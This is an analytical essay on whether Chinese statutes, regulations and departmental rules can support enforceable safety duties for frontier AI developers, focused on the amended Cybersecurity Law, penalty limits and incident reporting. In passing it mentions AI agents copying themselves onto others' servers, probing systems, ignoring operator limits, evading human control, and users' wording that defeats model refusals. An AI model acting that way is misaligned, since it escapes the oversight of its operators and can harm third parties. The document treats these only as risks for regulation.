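# Which Chinese laws can carry enforceable safety duties for frontier AI

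## What makes a safety duty enforceable in Chinese law

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through several layers of norms: statutes from the national legislature, regulations from the cabinet, rules from ministries and agencies, and a growing number of technical standards. No statute covers AI in general. A company that trains a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time) must instead follow laws written for other purposes, such as network security and data protection, and the rules that agencies have issued under those laws.

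Chinese officials have acknowledged the larger dangers of AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) collects the main statements. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control. In December 2024, seventeen leading companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, pledged to assess their models before release.

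*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) points out that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than binding legislation and still create no penalty for an organisation that ignores it. A company can be punished only if a legal norm of the right rank applies to it. In China, one statute determines who may impose a duty and another determines who may attach a penalty to it.

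### Who may impose a duty

The first of the two is the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs how other legal norms are made. It ranks laws (*falü*) directly below the constitution, and only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee (NPCSC) can pass them. Administrative regulations come next. The State Council, China's cabinet, can issue them either to implement a law or on matters within its own administrative powers, under Article 72 of the Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国立法法* (2023). Departmental rules, which ministries and agencies make, rank below both. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, the best-known Chinese AI rules, are departmental rules.

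Departmental rules all carry equal authority, so one ministry cannot overrule another by issuing a stricter rule. When a matter belongs to two or more departments, Article 92 requires them to issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for an administrative regulation. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that the 2023 revision also extended rule-making power to bodies "prescribed by national law", such as the State Cryptography Administration, a Communist Party entity with only a nominal state identity.

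Technical standards do not appear in the ranking. A company must follow a mandatory national standard (GB) because statutes require compliance with it, but may decline to follow a recommended one (GB/T).

Article 91 sets the limit that matters most for AI. A departmental rule must concern the implementation of a law or of a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without a basis in one of these, a department may not reduce the rights of citizens, companies or other organisations, add to their obligations, or enlarge its own powers. This limit predates the 2023 revision, since the State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017) added the same sentence to the regulation on how agencies draft rules.

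Suppose the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online services and generative AI, wanted to require every developer of large models to test whether its models help a novice build a biological weapon. That would be a new obligation, so the CAC would have to identify its authority in a higher-ranking legal norm. A statutory anchor is a provision of enacted law that can support such a duty or a rule imposing one.

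Article 91 of the Legislation Law requires "grounds" in a higher norm but does not define how specific they must be. On a strict reading, the higher norm must already impose a duty of roughly the same kind, which the department then fills in. On a loose reading, a general instruction to supervise a field would be enough. The difference matters because Article 20, the only clause on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, is a state-directed clause, meaning that it sets public goals for "the state" without ordering companies to do anything. Article 7 of the Legislation Law, which requires legal provisions to be explicit, specific and enforceable, favours the strict reading, but it is a drafting principle and not a test that would void a rule.

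Under Article 91, a State Council decision or order also counts as grounds, so the State Council could authorise a frontier testing duty without the legislature. The drawback of this route lies in the penalties.

State bodies mostly enforce the ranking among themselves. A department must file each new rule with the State Council within thirty days, and under Article 108 the State Council may modify or annul a rule it finds inappropriate. Article 110 lets companies and citizens recommend that the NPCSC review an administrative or local regulation that conflicts with a law, but it does not cover departmental rules. A developer who thought the CAC had overreached would in effect be asking the State Council to correct a central agency.

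Higher bodies sometimes strike down lower norms. The Global Times' *China's top legislature emphasizes correction of normative documents for legal consistency* (2023) reported that the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission had found fault with blanket local bans on fireworks and with local provisions that punished the close relatives of criminals, and that local authorities had to correct them. These cases involved local norms, so they are weak evidence of how a central agency's rule on AI would fare under similar review.

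Local legislatures could also create safety duties. Under Article 82, a province or a centrally governed city such as Shanghai may legislate on a matter that no national law or administrative regulation yet covers, unless the subject is reserved for national law. Such a duty would apply only within that locality and would lapse wherever a later national law contradicted it.

### Who may attach a penalty

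A safety duty is enforceable only if there is a sanction for breaching it. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) determines which sanctions each rank of legislation may create. It covers penalties imposed by administrative bodies, from warnings to business closure and short-term detention. Crimes are separate, and under Article 11 of the Legislation Law, only a law can define them.

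| Norm | May it add duties for companies? | Penalties it may create |
|---|---|---|
| Law (NPC or NPCSC) | Yes | Every type; only a law may restrict personal freedom |
| Administrative regulation (State Council) | Yes, to implement a law or within the State Council's own powers | Every type except restriction of personal freedom; where a law already penalises the conduct, only within that law's range |
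| Departmental rule (ministries and agencies) | Only with a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order | Details within the range of higher norms; where none exists, a warning, a notice of criticism or a capped fine |
| Standards and guidance documents | Not on their own | None |

Article 13 covers penalties in departmental rules. Where a law or administrative regulation already penalises the conduct, the department may spell out details but must stay within the acts, types of penalty and amounts set by that law or regulation. Where no law or administrative regulation exists on the matter, the department may create a warning, a public notice of criticism, or a fine up to a limit that the State Council sets.

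The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on carrying out the penalty law, sets that limit on fines low, at 100,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 US dollars). The cap rises to 200,000 yuan where the violation involves citizens' life and health or financial security and has had harmful consequences. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval, and the fine may not exceed what existing laws impose for similar conduct. The requirement of harmful consequences fits frontier safety badly because a duty such as testing a model before release is preventive. A developer who skips the test has broken the duty even if no harm follows, but the lower cap applies unless harm has occurred.

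A State Council decision is a weak basis for a safety duty. It can serve as grounds for a new duty under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, but it is neither a law nor an administrative regulation. So if nothing else covered the matter, a developer who ignored the duty would face only a warning, bad publicity and a fine too small to matter to a large AI company.

A law may also impose a duty without providing a penalty for breaking it. Under Article 11 of the Administrative Penalty Law, the State Council may supply the missing penalty in an administrative regulation, after hearings or other consultation. Article 13 has no equivalent provision for departments, so an agency cannot use its own rules to fill the gap. The State Council's 2024 guidelines on fines, *国务院关于进一步规范和监督罚款设定与实施的指导意见*, also bar rules from adding a fine where a law or regulation penalises conduct but does not include one.

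An order to stop operating may matter more to a frontier developer than the size of a fine. Article 9 classes orders to suspend or restrict business as penalties, so on the text of Article 13 a departmental rule can provide for them only where a higher norm already does. An agency may not avoid this limit by relabelling a penalty, because the State Council's 2021 notice forbids disguising penalties as other "management measures". But Article 28 requires an agency that punishes a violation to order the offender to correct it, and such an order is not among the penalties Article 9 names. The line between correction and punishment is open to argument, and the notice refers to possible disputes over it.

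Under Article 5 of the law, an agency cannot base a penalty on an unpublished provision, so it cannot punish a company solely for breaching an informal instruction. Article 16 bars every document below the rank of a rule from creating penalties, and the 2021 notice declares any attempt to do so void. Chinese technology laws overlap, but under Article 29 an agency may not fine a company twice for the same act. Where several provisions carry a fine for that act, the heaviest fine applies.

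A Chinese company awaiting approval to launch has good reason to follow even guidance that no one could enforce in court, because the regulator can withhold approval without fining anyone. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers of generative AI services that could shape public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But this leverage depends on the regulator's priorities and works mainly at the moment of public release, so it does little about a model that a developer trains and uses only in-house.

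### Five questions to put to a provision

Whether a provision can carry a safety duty depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. Which risk does it name?
4. Which authority can enforce it?
5. What sanction follows a breach?

An ordinary consumer rule shows how an enforceable duty works. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家市场监督管理总局关于废止和修改部分部门规章的决定* (2025) amended sixteen departmental rules, including those on online trading. Under the second paragraph of the new Article 18, a business that sells a service with automatic renewal must give customers a conspicuous and simple way to cancel or change it at any time, and may not charge unreasonable fees. The duty binds online traders who offer such a service, and is meant to protect customers from continuing to pay for something they no longer want. Market regulators enforce it.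 If no law or administrative regulation already sets a penalty, they order the trader to correct the violation by a deadline and may fine it up to 30,000 yuan.

The first paragraph of the same article requires the trader to draw customers' attention to the renewal beforehand. Regulators punish violations under Article 50 of the consumer protection law's implementing regulations, which are an administrative regulation. The article thus uses both arrangements that Article 13 of the penalty law permits: a small fine set by the department itself, and a sanction drawn from a higher-ranking norm. A frontier safety duty would need the second arrangement to carry a large fine.

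Provisions on AI can fail at any of the five. A clause directed at the state fails because it binds no company. An otherwise sound duty can fail because of its trigger. If the duty begins when a service opens to the public, a developer can train a dangerous model and run it internally for months without triggering it. The date a duty takes effect also matters, because Article 104 of the Legislation Law generally bars retroactive norms. A duty to run tests during training would therefore not apply to a model whose training had already ended.

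The fourth question has its own legal test in Article 17 of the penalty law, which allows an agency to punish only within its statutory functions. A power that a law gives to the police does not pass to the CAC just because the offence happened online.

### Content control and capability risk

The third question, about risk, requires a distinction that Chinese AI rules seldom make explicit. Content control consists of duties about what a system outputs or spreads. If a chatbot gives a user prohibited political material, its provider has breached such a duty, and the regulator locates the harm in the words and their circulation.

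Capability risk is danger from what a model can do or help others do. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on fifteen code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of its concerns was how often people with no professional skill succeeded in getting complete attack code. Such code contains nothing obscene or subversive, so a censor checking it for forbidden opinions would let it through. AI agents may produce no text to check, and Prabhakar and colleagues observe that a model acting through software tools can change an outside system before a person has reviewed anything.

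Some cases fall between content rules and capability tests. A chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself produces speech, and a duty to block forbidden text covers the worst sentences, which a phrase filter can catch. But the danger can also build up over weeks of private conversation with a vulnerable person, in messages that each look harmless. Addressing that would take a duty to test how the model behaves in long conversations with people in distress, which is much closer to a capability test. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation of human behaviour among its four catastrophic risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

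The distinction matters because a developer could satisfy every content duty in force and still release a model that writes working attack code. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current measures "primarily target content-level and security-related harms", and they think regulators could extend the existing assessments and monitoring to catastrophic risks. This is persuasive as a point about institutions, since an agency that already tests models before release could add new tests. The extension is harder in law because each new test would add to a developer's obligations, and Article 91 would again require a legal basis for it.

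Language blurs the distinction further, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and translators have to choose between them. The State Council's notice on penalties uses the word twice in a single phrase, once for citizens' life and health, where English would use "safety", and once for finance, where English would use "security". Translations of AI documents are also inconsistent. One text is known in English as the AI *Safety* Governance Framework and another as the Basic *Security* Requirements for generative AI services, though both original titles use *anquan*. In the University of Hong Kong's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025), an unofficial translation of Article 20 refers to the state strengthening "security supervision" of AI, but "safety supervision" would be just as faithful.

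A statutory duty to carry out an *anquan* assessment might therefore concern leaked data, seditious output or a model that evades human control, and only the rest of the provision can show which. This breadth helps a regulator who wants to interpret an old law to cover new dangers. It also means that the word "safety" in an English title is no evidence that anyone had catastrophic risk in mind.

### What a frontier duty contains

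Legal duties for frontier models usually require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run a copy. The usual standards for comparison are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

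## The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law has applied since 2017 to companies that run networks or sell network products in China. The NPCSC amended it on 28 October 2025, adding Article 20, the law's first provision on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20 is the natural place to start looking for a statutory basis for frontier AI safety duties, because it is part of a full law (*falü*), names AI, and refers to both risk assessment and supervision.

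### The text

The first paragraph of Article 20 is a single sentence whose subject is *guojia*, "the state", followed by five verbs. Jin Xin's *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026), an article in the People's Daily, quotes the adopted Chinese text.

| Chinese | Translation |
|---|---|
| 支持人工智能基础理论研究和算法等关键技术研发 | supports basic AI theory and the development of key technologies such as algorithms |
| 推进训练数据资源、算力等基础设施建设 | advances infrastructure such as training data and computing power |
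| 完善人工智能伦理规范 | improves ethical norms for AI |
| 加强风险监测评估和安全监管 | strengthens risk monitoring and assessment, and *anquan* supervision |
| 促进人工智能应用和健康发展 | promotes the application and healthy development of AI |

The sentence does not mention developers, providers or network operators, or contain *yingdang*, the word for "shall" that Chinese statutes usually use to impose a duty. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) translates the wording as "the state shall support", while *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, has "the state supports". Even with "shall", only the state would have an obligation.

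The phrase on risk is the one a safety regulator would want to use, but it is very short. "Strengthens" (*jiaqiang*) implies that some monitoring and supervision already exist. The phrase does not specify an assessment method, a threshold or whose systems the state will assess. "Risk" is also unqualified, so it could cover leaked data, fraud or a model that helps someone make a weapon.

Under the second paragraph, the state supports new ways of managing cybersecurity and the use of AI and other new technologies to protect networks better. AI appears here as a defensive tool, not a source of danger. Most of this paragraph is also old. CISTEC's *中国サイバーセキュリティ法の改正について* (2025), an analysis by a Japanese centre on trade controls, translates both the 2016 law and the amendment into Japanese. Under the second paragraph of Article 18 in the 2016 law, the state supported new management methods and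 the use of "new network technologies" for the same purpose. The NPCSC deleted that paragraph and put a nearly identical one into Article 20, with AI as the named example of a new technology. The old paragraph imposed nothing on companies, and the change gives no reason to think the new one does.

Article 20 is in Chapter II, "Support and Promotion of Cybersecurity", among provisions on standards, investment, public education and training. The chapter heading alone does not rule out duties, since Article 21, in the same chapter, requires the mass media to carry out cybersecurity education. The drafters could therefore have placed a duty on AI developers in this chapter.

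The chapter on legal liability sets no specific penalty for breaching the AI clause. Articles 61 to 77 attach penalties to breaches of specific articles, none of which are in Chapter II, where the clause appears. A few general provisions, such as those on civil liability and credit records, apply to any violation of the law, but a company cannot violate the AI clause because it imposes no duty on companies.

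Article 23 shows how the same law creates a duty when its drafters intend one. Like Article 20, it begins with the state, which "implements" a system of graded protection for networks. But its next sentence, which has no equivalent in Article 20, requires network operators to meet a list of obligations under that system, and Article 61 penalises those who fail.

### How the clause entered the law

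The AI clause came late in a revision mostly about penalties. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* traces the bill to September 2022, when the Party office that doubles as the CAC published a first draft for comment. The office sought comments on a second draft in March and April 2025, and the NPCSC held its first reading of the bill that September. According to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), the draft at that reading contained nothing on AI.

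A public consultation followed from 12 September to 11 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Standing Committee of National People's Congress adopted Cybersecurity Law Amendment*. Meanwhile, the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, which reworks bills between readings, reviewed the draft article by article. Its report of 24 October, which Geopolitechs translated, traces the clause to some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public. They wanted the law to respond to the rapid spread of AI by supporting innovation and infrastructure and by strengthening risk prevention. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reported 515 million generative AI users in China in June 2025, double the number six months earlier.

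Officials from the CAC attended the committee's meeting on 28 September. The clause that the committee proposed contained no new power over AI, and it is unknown whether the officials had asked for one.

The best evidence of the drafters' intent comes from Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, the NPCSC's working body on legislation. At a press conference on 23 October, he described the planned article as a *yuanzexing guiding*, a "provision of principle", on AI safety and development, according to the state broadcaster's report, 央视新闻's *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). Chinese lawyers use the term for clauses that set a direction and leave the specifics to other provisions. Wang's remark is not binding, because only the NPCSC can officially interpret a law, but he spoke for a body that had helped draft the bill, and he had no obvious reason to play the clause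 down. In China Daily's English account of the same briefing, *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025), he presented the clause as a way to balance technological development and security.

The wording changed once more before the vote. Under the committee's text of 24 October, the state would strengthen the monitoring and assessment of "*anquan* risks", and "innovate and strengthen" the *anquan* supervision of AI. The text that the NPCSC adopted four days later merged these into one phrase. It dropped "innovate", *anquan* before "risk", and the repeated "AI" before "supervision". It also added the "application" of AI to the goals at the end of the sentence. NPC Observer lists a further report on revisions dated 27 October, probably the source of these changes.

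Dropping *anquan* made "risk" broader, if anything. Dropping "innovate" was less helpful to regulators, because an instruction to innovate in supervising AI would have been decent textual support for a new instrument, such as mandatory capability tests before release. "Strengthen" fits more naturally with doing more of what agencies already do. The drafters may have just been tidying up, since the second paragraph already refers to innovation in managing cybersecurity. "The state" is the subject throughout both versions, so the committee had proposed no company duty for the NPCSC to remove at the last minute.

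An official and a legal scholar have since described the clause in similarly general terms. The official, from the CAC's legal bureau, told the People's Daily that the amendment includes both measures to support AI development and safety provisions. Zhao Peng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the paper that it reflects a policy of pursuing development and security together.

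The same article describes a recent penalty against a Beijing company whose app offered AI avatars. The app had been collecting data on which other apps its users installed and deleted, and it demanded unnecessary access to storage when they uploaded pictures for the avatars. The cyberspace authorities ordered the company to correct this and gave it a warning and a fine. They acted because the app took more personal information than it needed, and an ordinary photo app that did the same would have broken the same rules.

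China Services Info's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law highlighting safe AI development* reports that Hao Ping, a member of the NPCSC, called for a legislative framework to make AI technologies comply with security standards, with forward-looking assessments and continuous monitoring. Article 20 has the state strengthen assessment and monitoring, but it contains no framework for developers to comply with.

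### What commentators have made of it

Article 20 does not require AI companies to assess the risks of their models. At most, a company can infer from the text that the state intends to get better at assessing AI risk. Some accounts nevertheless make the clause sound like regulation of companies. Reed Smith (2025), a law firm, told clients that the amendments bring "multiple new and enhanced compliance requirements", and listed "dedicated provisions on artificial intelligence governance" among the main changes. Xu (2025) put the regulation of AI in the title of a post for an EU advice service, *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability*. A compliance officer who read only these summaries could easily conclude that Chinese law now requires AI companies to carry out risk assessments.

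Translation adds to the confusion. Yicai Global's *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom* reported that the draft included "devising and tightening AI safety regulations". The Chinese word translated as "regulations" is *jianguan*, which means supervision, but English readers will take it to mean written rules. "Devising" translates the verb that the NPCSC later removed.

Other commentators have read the article as little more than industrial policy. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the article declares state support for research, infrastructure and the use of AI in cybersecurity. Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* (2025) also emphasises support for research and infrastructure, though it identifies a concern with good AI governance as well. The Library of Congress is right about the article's legal form, but its summary omits the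 phrase on risk, which contains the only words that a safety regulator might be able to use.

Zhang Yanlai, who heads a law firm in Zhejiang, thinks the clause provides a legal foundation for future AI safety regulations, according to Caixin Global. He also thinks that adding AI provisions to existing laws is more practical while a general AI law is not ready. His view is compatible with the points above, because Article 20 might impose no duties on developers now but still allow the CAC to impose them later.

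### Could the CAC base a testing duty on Article 20?

The argument that it could runs as follows:

1. A departmental rule may add to companies' obligations if it implements a law.
2. Article 20 belongs to a law and provides for risk monitoring, risk assessment and *anquan* supervision of AI.
3. Article 9 of the same law makes the CAC responsible for coordinating cybersecurity work and for related supervision.
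4. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities is a form of risk assessment.
5. The CAC may therefore issue a rule that requires developers to test their models.

Nobody disputes the limit in Article 91 of the Legislation Law. The description of Article 20 is accurate but incomplete, because the article makes the state the assessor. The state can strengthen its assessment of AI risk without ordering developers to do anything. For example, it can pay its own institutes to test models, as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology did with code-generation models. Imposing a duty on developers is another way to strengthen assessment, but Article 20 does not specify it.

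The CAC does have responsibility under Article 9, but it is narrower than the argument needs. The telecommunications and police authorities are responsible for their own parts of cybersecurity work. Article 78 also defines cybersecurity as the ability to keep networks running reliably and to protect the data on them, by preventing attacks, intrusions, interference, destruction, illegal use and accidents. Tests of whether a model can break into computer systems, or whether an AI agent would copy itself onto other people's servers, fit this definition well. A test of whether a model helps a novice to grow a pathogen fits only if "illegal use" of a network covers every crime that someone plans with a chatbot.

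The phrase on risk in Article 20 has no such limit, so it could be read as extending the field to AI risk in general. But the NPCSC did not extend the CAC's responsibilities under Article 9 to match, and biological risk also falls within other ministries' responsibilities, so the CAC could not issue such a rule alone.

The largest gap in Article 20 is that it gives the state a task without defining what developers must do or authorising an agency to define it. Other articles of the Cybersecurity Law expressly delegate such powers. Article 25 has the cyberspace authorities and other departments publish catalogues of the equipment that needs security certification before sale. Article 33 leaves the scope and protection of critical information infrastructure (systems such as power grids and payment networks) to the State Council. Article 39, the closest model for AI, requires operators of this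 infrastructure to undergo a security assessment if they need to send important data abroad, under measures that the cyberspace authorities and other departments draw up. One comparable sentence about frontier models would have made Article 20 a clear legal basis for developers' duties.

This counts heavily against the argument but does not refute it. Article 91 does not require an express delegation, so the loose reading of "grounds" is still possible.

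Past practice supports the loose reading. Under Article 24 of the Data Security Law, the state establishes a security review system for data processing that may affect national security, but the article does not require any company to apply for a review. The Cybersecurity Review Measures, a departmental rule in force since February 2022, added that duty for platform operators that hold the personal information of more than one million users, which must apply before they list their shares abroad. The CAC and twelve other departments issued the rule and named the Data Security Law as one of its legal bases. In 2023 the CAC and six other agencies named the Cybersecurity Law as a legal basis for the Interim Measures on generative AI, although that law did not yet mention AI.

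These precedents show that the CAC is willing to build company duties on general clauses and that the State Council has let it do so, but not that such duties would survive a serious challenge. The comparison with data reviews is also imperfect. Article 24 of the Data Security Law creates a review procedure for data processing that companies carry out, so requiring companies to apply for review is a fairly natural way to make the procedure work. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law creates no procedure that a testing duty could complete. The Interim Measures could draw on existing duties for network operators, such as those on prohibited content and personal information, so they did not need to rely on a clause about the state's goals.

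The CAC could probably issue a testing rule under the amended law without much resistance from above, but it would be relying more on the State Council's tolerance than on the wording of Article 20. It may also be hard to tell whether a future rule relies on Article 20, because Chinese departmental rules usually list their parent laws in the opening article without citing particular provisions. An AI rule that opens with "in accordance with the Cybersecurity Law" could equally be relying on the law's older duties for network operators.

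Even if the rule were valid, the CAC might lack the power to attach a fine to it. A department may create a small fine of its own only where no law or administrative regulation yet exists on the matter. To justify the testing duty, the CAC would have to argue that Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law already governs AI risk assessment. But if the law already covers the matter without setting a penalty, the CAC arguably cannot create even a small fine.

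The State Council does not face this problem. It could issue an administrative regulation that treats capability testing as a way for the state to strengthen risk assessment under Article 20. It could also set penalties well above the cap on departmental fines, whether or not the Cybersecurity Law counts as an existing law on the subject. The CAC would then have secure grounds to fill in the technical details. But the State Council may also regulate matters within its own administrative powers, so it could very likely have adopted such a regulation before the amendment, and Article 20 mainly adds political encouragement.

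## The Cybersecurity Law's duties on operators and products

Older provisions of the Cybersecurity Law impose duties directly on companies, which Article 20 does not, and several carry fines. The NPCSC adopted most of these provisions in 2016, before companies offered large language models to the public. Whether they can support safety duties for frontier AI depends on how broadly words such as "network", "defect" and "tool" can be interpreted.

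### Who counts as a network operator

The law's duties fall mainly on network operators, which Article 78 defines as owners and managers of networks and providers of network services. A network is a system of computers or other terminals and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information according to certain rules. Article 2 limits the law to networks built, operated, maintained or used within mainland China.

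A frontier developer fits this definition even if it has no customers and uses its models only in-house. The linked processors on which it trains a model store and process information, so they form a network, and the company that owns or manages them is an operator. A developer that rents computing power probably manages the part it rents, while the cloud company owns it, and the law does not divide the duties between them.

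A developer that hosts its model keeps the weights on its own servers and receives users' requests over the internet. This makes it both a network operator and a provider of a network service, with duties in both roles.

It is less clear how the law applies to downloadable models. A file of weights is not a network, and a company that downloads the file and runs it on its own servers becomes the operator. The publisher may still be a provider of a "network product", a term that Article 78 leaves undefined. An agency could make a decent case that the product rules apply, because weights are useful only with software that runs them, often on networked computers. But after release, the publisher could do little to comply beyond withdrawing the file, warning users and offering a corrected version, and the old copies would keep working. Article 24 also requires providers to maintain the security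 of their products for the period set by the rules or the parties' agreement, and a free release may have no such period.

Article 11 contains the broadest duty in the law. Anyone who builds or operates a network, or provides services through one, must take technical and other necessary measures to keep it secure and to "prevent cyber-related illegal and criminal activities", in CSET's translation. This could include stopping customers from using a model to attack others. However, Article 11 ties these measures to laws, administrative regulations and mandatory national standards, which have to supply most of the duty's content. The chapter on legal liability sets no specific penalty for breaching Article 11.

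### Protecting networks and model weights

Article 23 requires operators to protect networks from interference, damage and unauthorised access, and to prevent the theft, leaking or alteration of network data. An operator must put someone in charge of security, take technical measures against attacks and intrusions, monitor its network, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also classify its data, back up important data and use encryption.

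The level of defence required depends on which of five ranks applies. A translator's note from CSET explains that a successful attack at rank one would harm individuals and organisations without threatening social order or national security. At rank three it would threaten national security or severely threaten social order, and at rank five it would threaten national security to an exceptional degree.

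These ranks measure the damage from an attack on the system, so a model does not need stronger protection merely because it could harm outsiders. But if a foreign group stole a model that could find and exploit flaws in power-grid software, the theft itself might threaten national security. A regulator could reasonably demand a high rank for the servers that hold such a model. The weights also count as "network data", which Article 78 defines as electronic data that networks collect, store, transmit, process or generate. Article 23 therefore already covers the protection of weights, one of the usual duties for frontier developers, although it has no standard specific to weights.

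The list of obligations in Article 23 ends with "other obligations prescribed by laws and administrative regulations". This clause is probably the best basis in the law for a new safety duty. If the State Council issued a regulation requiring developers to contain AI agents securely during tests, a developer that ignored it would breach Article 23, and the fines in Article 61 would apply without a new penalty clause. The CAC could not add a duty this way on its own, because the clause does not cover departmental rules.

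The State Council could use Article 23 only to add duties that serve the article's purpose. Duties to contain agents and guard model weights would fit because they protect networks and data. A duty to test whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen would need another legal basis, since such testing protects neither.

Article 40 requires operators of critical information infrastructure, but not ordinary operators, to assess the security and potential risks of their networks at least once a year and send the results to the department that oversees them. The authorities might designate the servers behind a widely used model as critical information infrastructure, since Article 33 lists public information services among the important sectors. Even then, the annual assessment would concern network security, and operators would not be expressly required to test what the model can do.

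Infrastructure operators must also undergo a national security review when they buy network products or services that may affect national security. A power company that bought a frontier model to help run its grid could trigger this review under Article 37. The buyer faces a fine of one to ten times the purchase price for skipping the review, but a developer that wanted the sale would have good reason to cooperate.

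### Is a dangerous capability a defect?

Article 24 covers providers of network products and services. When they discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in what they provide, they must immediately take remedial measures, inform users and report to the authorities. If dangerous capabilities count as such risks, Chinese law already requires developers to report and reduce them.

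The 2016 Chinese text reads *anquan quexian, loudong deng fengxian*, and the amendment did not change this wording. A closer translation is "risks such as security defects and vulnerabilities". The word *deng* means "and the like", so the list is open, but its examples suggest what other kinds of risk it covers.

A regulator who favoured a broad reading could start with the first example, which could equally be translated as "safety defects" because *anquan* means both "security" and "safety". The law lists defects separately from vulnerabilities, which suggests that a defect need not be a flaw that attackers can exploit. On this view, a chatbot that gives working attack code to a novice has a safety defect, even if its own software runs correctly.

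The argument for a narrow reading is that defects and vulnerabilities are faults, and a model that writes good attack code because it is good at writing code has no such fault. The duty to inform users also makes more sense for ordinary flaws, because a warning about a weak password system helps customers protect themselves, while a notice that a model can build malware would mainly help people looking for such a model. The law's definition of cybersecurity also fits hacking skills far better than knowledge of pathogens.

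Whether Article 24 applies may depend largely on whether a safeguard has failed. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests. If users discover wording that defeats the refusals, the product has a weakness that outsiders can exploit, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a vulnerability. An agent that ignores its operator's limits is also malfunctioning. Article 24 plausibly covers both failures when they threaten networks, but probably not the model's underlying capability. Oddly, a developer that released a capable model without safeguards could then argue that it had less to report, because nothing had failed.

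Even on the broad reading, the duty begins only when a provider discovers the risk. Article 24 does not require anyone to look for risks, so a developer that never tests its model's hacking capabilities might have nothing to report. The article also does not naturally cover a model that the developer has not yet provided to anyone.

The CAC could settle some of these doubts with a departmental rule, since Article 24 requires providers to inform users and report "in accordance with regulations". A rule listing which failures of AI safeguards count as security defects would build on an existing duty and penalty. If it kept to a reasonable meaning of "defect", it would have a much firmer legal basis than a testing rule based on Article 20, though it would not oblige developers to test.

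### Incident plans and reports

Article 27 requires network operators to prepare emergency plans and promptly deal with risks such as vulnerabilities, viruses, attacks and intrusions. When an incident endangers cybersecurity, they must immediately activate the plan, take remedial measures and report to the authorities.

The CAC specified how to report cybersecurity incidents in measures that took effect on 1 November 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the measures create no new substantive obligations. The duty to report comes from the Cybersecurity Law and related statutes, and the CAC supplied the deadlines and procedures. This makes the measures a useful model for a future AI rule.

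The CAC's published answers to reporters set out the deadlines. An ordinary operator must report an incident to the provincial cyberspace authorities within four hours. If the incident affects critical information infrastructure, the operator must notify the police and the department responsible for protecting that infrastructure within one hour. Operators must also report suspected crimes to the police.

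The initial report covers the affected systems, the time and nature of the incident, its impact, and the measures taken so far. The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* (translated by China Law Library) also require a preliminary analysis of the causes, along with leads such as possible attackers and exploited vulnerabilities. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the operator must submit a fuller analysis, including who was responsible and what it has corrected. A regulator investigating a dangerous AI agent would want much the same information.

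However, the measures apply only after harm occurs. According to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, an incident must have damaged a network, an information system, or the data or applications on it, and had negative effects on the country, society and the economy. The causes include human action and software defects, so the definition could cover a malfunctioning AI agent. But if a developer catches its agent probing another company's servers and stops it before it does any damage, the developer has no incident to report. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some dangers before harm occurs.

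Reporting is mandatory only if the harm also reaches "relatively major", the second-lowest of the measures' four severity levels. Examples in Inside Privacy (2025), a legal blog, include a leak of personal information affecting at least one million people and direct economic losses above 5 million yuan. The CAC based the grading guide on a recommended national standard and gave the grades legal effect by attaching the guide to a departmental rule. It could add examples of AI incidents in the same way, as long as they met the definition of harm.

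Under the measures, operators that took reasonable precautions, reduced the damage and reported on time may receive lighter penalties or none. The authorities punish operators more heavily when reporting late, reporting falsely or concealing an incident leads to major harm. The measures refer to existing laws for the penalties, according to China Law Library's translation.

### Tools for breaking into networks

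Article 29 forbids individuals and organisations from illegally intruding into other people's networks, disrupting them or stealing their data. It also forbids providing programs or tools "specifically used" for such activities. This ban is one of the few provisions in the law that address what software can help people do, and it applies even if no customer has yet used the tool.

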